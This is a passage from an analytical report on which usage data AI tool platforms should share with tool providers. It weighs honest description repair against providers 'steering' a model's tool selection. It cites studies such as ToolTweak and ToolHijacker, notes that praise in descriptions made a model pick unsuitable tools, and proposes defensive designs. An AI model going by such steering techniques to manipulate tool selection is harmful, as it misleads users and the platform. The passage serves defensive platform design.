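Only the telecom gain was too large to attribute to chance. Without traces, the edits barely helped on telecom tasks, and the average cost per task nearly tripled, from $0.10 to $0.29. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute such increases partly to longer tool files, which the agent has to read each time. A developer working without traces may therefore make a tool's files longer without improving the tool.

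The result from editing only the descriptions suggests that much of the benefit came from changing the code, although that version of AT-AT also received the traces in a less convenient form. The gains were also less clear when five different models used the tools. Success rose by about 2 points on airline tasks and 3 on retail tasks but fell by 1 on telecom tasks. Chance could explain all three changes. This may be the more realistic test, because a public weather tool has to work with many models.

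Netflix also tried AT-AT on three tool servers that its staff use, this time changing only the descriptions. The figures compare the original and edited descriptions on the same new tasks.

| | Developer tools (10 tasks) | Chat search (5 tasks) | Engineering guidance (11 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 8 |
| Tool calls | 176 → 133 | 121 → 86 | 114 → 76 |
| Failed calls | 15 → 10 | 73 → 37 | 0 → 0 |

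Two extra passes out of 11 could easily be luck, and a separate score for answer quality fell from 88% to 80% on the developer tools. But the cost per session fell by 18–38%, and the agent needed between a quarter and a third fewer calls. A provider who looked only at call counts would have thought the edits had failed. Call counts are therefore a poor guide to quality for an honest developer, though they are exactly what a provider who is steering the agent needs to measure success.

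AT-AT used whole conversations but no selection rates. Netflix could see the conversations because it ran both the agents and the tools. A weather company whose app runs in ChatGPT sees only the calls, so it can't tell whether the model used the forecast or whether the user had to ask again. Information about what happened after the call is probably the most useful data a platform could add for repairing tools.

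Traces can also show where two tools overlap. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Oracle that compares an agent's calls with the correct ones, then edits both the agent's instructions and the tool descriptions. In one example, two tools both listed countries, and the agent picked the wrong one for a question about investing. The system added a short rule to each description saying which kind of question the tool was for. It raised the share of calls with the right tool and the right parameter values by 5–20% relative to other methods. Such rules are easy to write when one company owns both tools, but a weather company has little reason to tell a model when to use a competitor's tool instead.

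### How much feedback a good description needs

A study from Microsoft suggests that developers need surprisingly little feedback to describe a tool well. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, worked on a workplace assistant with nine skills, such as searching the web and scheduling meetings. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model writes a description from the skill's name.
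2. The assistant handles a set of practice requests for which the correct skill is known.
3. The system collects false positives, which are requests the skill took by mistake, and false negatives, which are requests it should have received but didn't.
4. The language model reads these mistakes and rewrites the description.

The researchers replaced one skill's description at a time and tested the assistant on 372 invented requests. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when the assistant fails to use the right skill or uses a wrong one.

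| Description of the skill | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Existing, tuned by hand | 79.4% |
| Written from the name, no feedback | 78.4% |
| One rewrite with feedback | 79.2% |
| Up to ten rewrites with feedback | 79.2% |

The automatic process took 3.8 minutes per skill, compared with 120 minutes by hand. Allowing one rewrite worked as well as allowing up to ten, and the description written without feedback scored only a point lower than the hand-tuned one. Repeated runs varied by about 0.8 points, so the benefit of feedback is hard to distinguish from noise. But the other eight skills kept their hand-tuned descriptions throughout, so the loss might be larger if all nine developers had to work without feedback.

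Feedback helped more on ToolBench, where the system had to search about 16,000 tools with poor original descriptions. Writing new descriptions without feedback raised the F1 score by about 2 points. One rewrite with feedback brought the total gain to 4.5 points, and allowing up to 30 rewrites brought it to 5.1.

This finding means that an honest developer who gets one useful report loses little by missing the next 29. But a steering provider may also need only one rewrite, as ToolTweak's attacker nearly did on DeepSeek, so limiting repeated feedback may not achieve much. The limit looks more worthwhile if the platform also paraphrases descriptions. Repeated feedback then regained 5–12 points of selection rate for ToolTweak's attacker, whereas going from one rewrite to 30 gained honest developers well under a point on ToolBench. This comparison is rough because the two studies measure different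 things.

The kind of mistake made little difference either. On the workplace assistant, F1 scores with false positives, false negatives or both differed by less than 0.7 points, which is within the noise. A provider's server receives the requests that its tool took by mistake, but not the ones that went to a rival. If the result holds elsewhere, an honest developer can therefore write a good description without the data that only the platform has. The developer would still have to recognise the mistakes without the labels that made this easy in the study. A request for weather in San Francisco is an obvious mistake for a tool that covers only Europe, but other mistakes may look like normal calls.

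Rewriting a tool's description can't fix some problems. Two of the nine skills improved greatly on the practice requests but not on the test, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that their purposes overlapped with those of other skills. Five equally good weather tools overlap completely. No single one is the correct choice, so more feedback can't help their developers find the correct description and can only help one of them take requests from the others.

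### Deciding whether to keep investing

A developer may care less about having a good description than about knowing whether users have any chance of finding the tool. Jonathan, the developer who heard of apps getting only bot traffic, had already built many medical self-help apps and wanted to see analytics before committing to build more for ChatGPT. He asked for the top apps in each category, their traffic and how users found them.

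Developers in the thread *Is there an analytics dashboard for published ChatGPT Apps?* wanted more basic figures, such as active users, installations and how many people come back. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a developer proposed giving every new app a small amount of guaranteed exposure so that it wouldn't stay at zero usage for long. The developer also complained that the apps in the store never seemed to change and asked for rankings based on actual use.

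Larger companies had similar problems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported in March that ChatGPT's more than 300 app integrations were hard to find. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, the apps had brought companies little traffic, and some companies had received little data on how people used them. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was still early in building the system and that parts of the developer experience needed to improve.

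These complaints show that missing data can delay investment, but not how often. Disappointed developers are more likely to post on a forum, and low traffic would have discouraged them even with a perfect dashboard. The data is also hard to share safely. Jonathan could use a list of the top apps and their traffic to decide whether the market was worth entering, but a steering provider could use the same list to choose whose description to copy.

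### What Apple's tracking restrictions cost advertisers

Advertising offers better measurements of what companies lose when a platform cuts off data. In 2021, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, so Meta, which owns Facebook, lost much of the data it had used to choose who saw each ad.

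Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, studied how this affected online shops. Shops that had relied heavily on Meta's ads lost 8% to 40% of their revenue relative to shops that had relied on them less, depending on the estimation method. Smaller shops suffered most of the losses. An earlier version of the paper found that people clicked 37% less often on the most affected type of ad, which Meta aimed at likely buyers.

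Shops moved some of their spending to Google, but this didn't make up for the loss. Daniel McCarthy, one of the researchers, told Smith Brain Trust (2024), a business school publication, that small companies couldn't just switch to another channel and "just took the hit."

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They examined campaigns on Meta that used data from outside Meta's apps, such as purchases on a shop's website. Losing this data, they estimated, would raise the median cost of gaining a customer by 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, and would hurt small advertisers disproportionately. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time, and one of those two owned shares in it, as they disclose. Meta had no right to block the paper over its findings.

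These percentages don't apply to tool providers, because Meta's software used the missing data to find people who were likely to buy a particular product. A weather provider doesn't have to find people who want a forecast, because the user asks for one and the model picks a tool. If ChatGPT stopped reporting selection rates, its model would still have the user's request and every tool's description, so it would choose as it did before. The immediate loss to an honest provider should therefore be much smaller, though it could grow if the provider failed to notice a problem or stopped improving its tool.

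The finding about small companies is more likely to apply. A large weather company can rely on its own logs and tests, but a small one has few calls to study and may depend on the platform's reports. Withholding those reports could then protect large providers, including those that are steering AI systems, from smaller competitors.

### When a hidden rule misleads honest people

Secrecy can also harm the organisation that keeps the secret. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study decisions such as whether to approve a loan, where applicants can change some of their details to look better. They define the price of opacity as:

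price of opacity = error rate when the rule is hidden − error rate when the rule is public

Suppose a lender gives applicants a score, and people who start with at least 50 will repay. Anyone can add up to 10 points through superficial changes, such as opening an extra credit card. The lender knows this, so it sets the pass mark at 60. If the mark is public, everyone who starts between 50 and 59 raises their score to 60 and passes. Nobody below 50 can reach it, so the lender makes no mistakes.

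Now suppose the lender hides the mark, and applicants guess from their friends' results that it is 57. Those who start between 50 and 56 stop at 57 and fail. Those at 57, 58 or 59 think they have already passed, do nothing and also fail. If 20% of all applicants start between 50 and 59, this three-point error causes the lender to wrongly reject 20% of applicants, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points.

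Ghalme and colleagues tested this with about 20,000 loan records from Prosper, a lending website, and simulated how applicants would respond. Hiding the lending rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant could learn from only a few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had very little information, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under a public rule failed under the hidden one.

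People with few useful contacts did worst. In one simulated case, the lender would have approved a woman on her real details. But it had rejected nearly everyone she knew, so she misunderstood the rule, changed her details and was rejected.

Similar mistakes could happen on a tool platform. For example, the provider with the best forecasts for Norway might hear that models choose tools with short descriptions more often, and delete the sentence about its Norwegian weather stations. A model may then send a question about Oslo to another tool, so the provider loses a call and the user gets a worse forecast.

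The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy improves decisions. In the loan example, it is high partly because the lender sets its pass mark on the assumption that applicants know the rule. A model that takes tool descriptions at face value isn't adjusted for providers' attempts to steer it, so telling providers exactly what makes it choose a tool could make its choices worse.

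A platform can tell providers some things and withhold others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a partial but truthful announcement can work better than full disclosure. In one of its examples, with the numbers multiplied by 100, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200. Only people at 190 or above are qualified, and the pass mark is 200. For each person, passing is worth the effort of gaining up to 100 points.

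If the mark is public, everyone who starts at 100 or above raises their score to 200. The 45% of people between 100 and 190 pass when they shouldn't. Suppose instead the organisation says only that the mark is either 180 or 200, and people think 180 is 90% likely. Anyone below 180 who tries to pass aims for 180 and fails. For people already above 180, reaching 200 removes a 10% risk of failure, which is worth no more than 10 points of effort. Only those above 190 make that effort, so only qualified people pass.

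This works because people believe the wrong mark is much more likely. A platform rarely knows what thousands of providers believe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement can be computationally very hard. More simply, they suggest revealing which features a rule ignores. A platform that removes praise before its model reads a description could tell everyone that superlatives have no effect. Honest developers could then stop worrying about superlatives, although the announcement would also give steering providers a clue about the defence.

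### Comparing honest and steering uses

The table compares what each kind of data does for an honest developer and for a provider that is steering the model.

| Data | Honest use | Steering use |
|---|---|---|
| Error logs | High: show what to repair | Low: mostly concern calls the tool has already won |
| What happened after a call | High: shows whether the result helped the user | Low, unless the report also reveals the number of calls |
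| The tool's own call counts | Medium: show whether anyone uses the tool | Medium: reveal large gains, but the provider already has them |
| Selection rate | Medium: shows when an edit has damaged a listing | High: measures the effect of each new wording |
| Request samples | Medium: reveal unmet needs and confusing parameters | Medium: two samples were nearly as useful as ten in ToolTweak |
| Requests that rivals won | Medium: reveal gaps in the tool | High: show which requests to write for |
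| Rivals' shares | Medium: show whether a market is worth entering | High: show whose text to copy |

These ratings are judgements, since no experiment measured both uses of the same data. They suggest that a platform can share data about calls a tool has already received more freely than data about how the model chose. The main exception is investment decisions, because an honest company sometimes needs to know how it compares with its competitors.

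### Designs for selective sharing

Six designs are meant to preserve more of the data's honest uses than its uses for steering. None comes with a trial showing that it slows steering, and four are proposals.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Error logs without selection rates | Proposal, with evidence that such data helps honest developers |
| Own counts without rivals' shares | In use at Bing, Google and ChatGPT's Business Hub |
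| Synthetic request samples | Proposal, though Zhou and colleagues trained their system on invented requests |
| Tests run by the platform | Proposal |
| More data for verified providers | In use at ChatGPT's Business Hub, for a different purpose |
| A waiting period after edits | Proposal |

Of the data a platform could share, error logs without selection rates have the best evidence of helping honest developers. A provider can already record errors on its own server, so the platform should focus on failures that the server can't detect. For example, it could report that the model often ignored a tool's forecasts because they gave no time zone. The platform would have to summarise the conversations or remove personal details, which would make the reports less useful than AT-AT's full traces. It also shouldn't report errors as a share of all the times the model considered the tool, because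 the provider could work out the tool's selection rate from that figure.

If a platform reports a tool's own counts but not rivals' shares, a developer with no calls still can't tell whether there is any demand. Publishing the total number of weather requests would help, but it would also let every weather provider calculate its selection rate. The platform could instead publish a wide range that it rarely updates. If it reports between 10,000 and 100,000 weather requests a week, a provider with 4,000 weekly calls knows only that its selection rate is between 4% and 40%. This shows that demand exists, but the range is too wide for testing a new wording.

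Synthetic request samples are invented examples that resemble real requests, such as "Will it rain in Bergen tomorrow?" They protect users' privacy better than real requests, if the platform doesn't copy unusual details. Zhou and colleagues used synthetic requests to produce descriptions about as good as hand-tuned ones, but the test requests were synthetic too, so the descriptions' value with real users is less certain. Steering providers could also use published samples, but they can already invent their own, as ToolHijacker's attacker did. Publishing samples would therefore mainly save small honest developers some work.

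The platform could also test each tool and report specific mistakes. For a weather tool that covers only Europe, it might run 50 European requests that no other available tool can answer and 50 requests for American cities. It would then report how often the model failed to call the tool in the first set and called it by mistake in the second. The report would leave out requests that several tools could answer equally well, which are the ones a provider trying to steer the model toward its own tool most wants to win.

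Such a test might even discourage exaggeration. In Wang's experiments, praise made GPT-5.4-nano choose an unsuitable tool much more often, and a platform's test would count those extra calls as mistakes. Deciding the right answer for each request is the difficult part. Experts wrote 372 test cases for Microsoft's nine skills, about 41 per skill. At that rate, a catalogue of 10,000 tools would need over 400,000. A language model could write most of them, but some of its answers would be wrong.

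One commercial product already gives more data to companies that verify their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* announced in November 2026 that companies could use a new Business Hub to claim their business and see how people engage with it. *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the hub shows mentions, clicks to the company's website and "discovery topics", common themes in conversations that cite the site. The figures Schwartz lists are about businesses and their websites, not tool calls. A company proves its identity by answering a call or text to its main number, or by changing a setting on its web domain.

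Verifying a provider's identity doesn't show that its descriptions are honest, but it makes it harder for a company to get extra reports through fake accounts and gives the company something to lose if the platform catches it steering AI systems. A platform could withdraw detailed reports from a verified provider that broke the rules while leaving its tool available. Platforms should base access to detailed reports on identity and conduct rather than size or sales, because small developers would otherwise get the least data when they need it most.

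The last design is a waiting period after each edit. The platform would publish daily selection rates for a description only after it had been live and unchanged for 30 days, and would never release the figures from those first 30 days. Unlike an ordinary delay, this would stop a provider from publishing a new version every day and collecting the results later. Testing ten versions would take at least 310 days, even if the provider had written them all in advance. A developer who rarely edits would still get frequent reports for most of the year.

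A waiting period would do the most harm after an honest mistake, when a developer needs information quickly. The platform could keep sending error logs during the 30 days and warn the developer if the selection rate fell by more than half. A steering provider would also benefit from that warning, but it would learn only that a version had failed badly, not which of two successful versions was better. It could still count calls on its own server, so the waiting period would mainly hide small gains.
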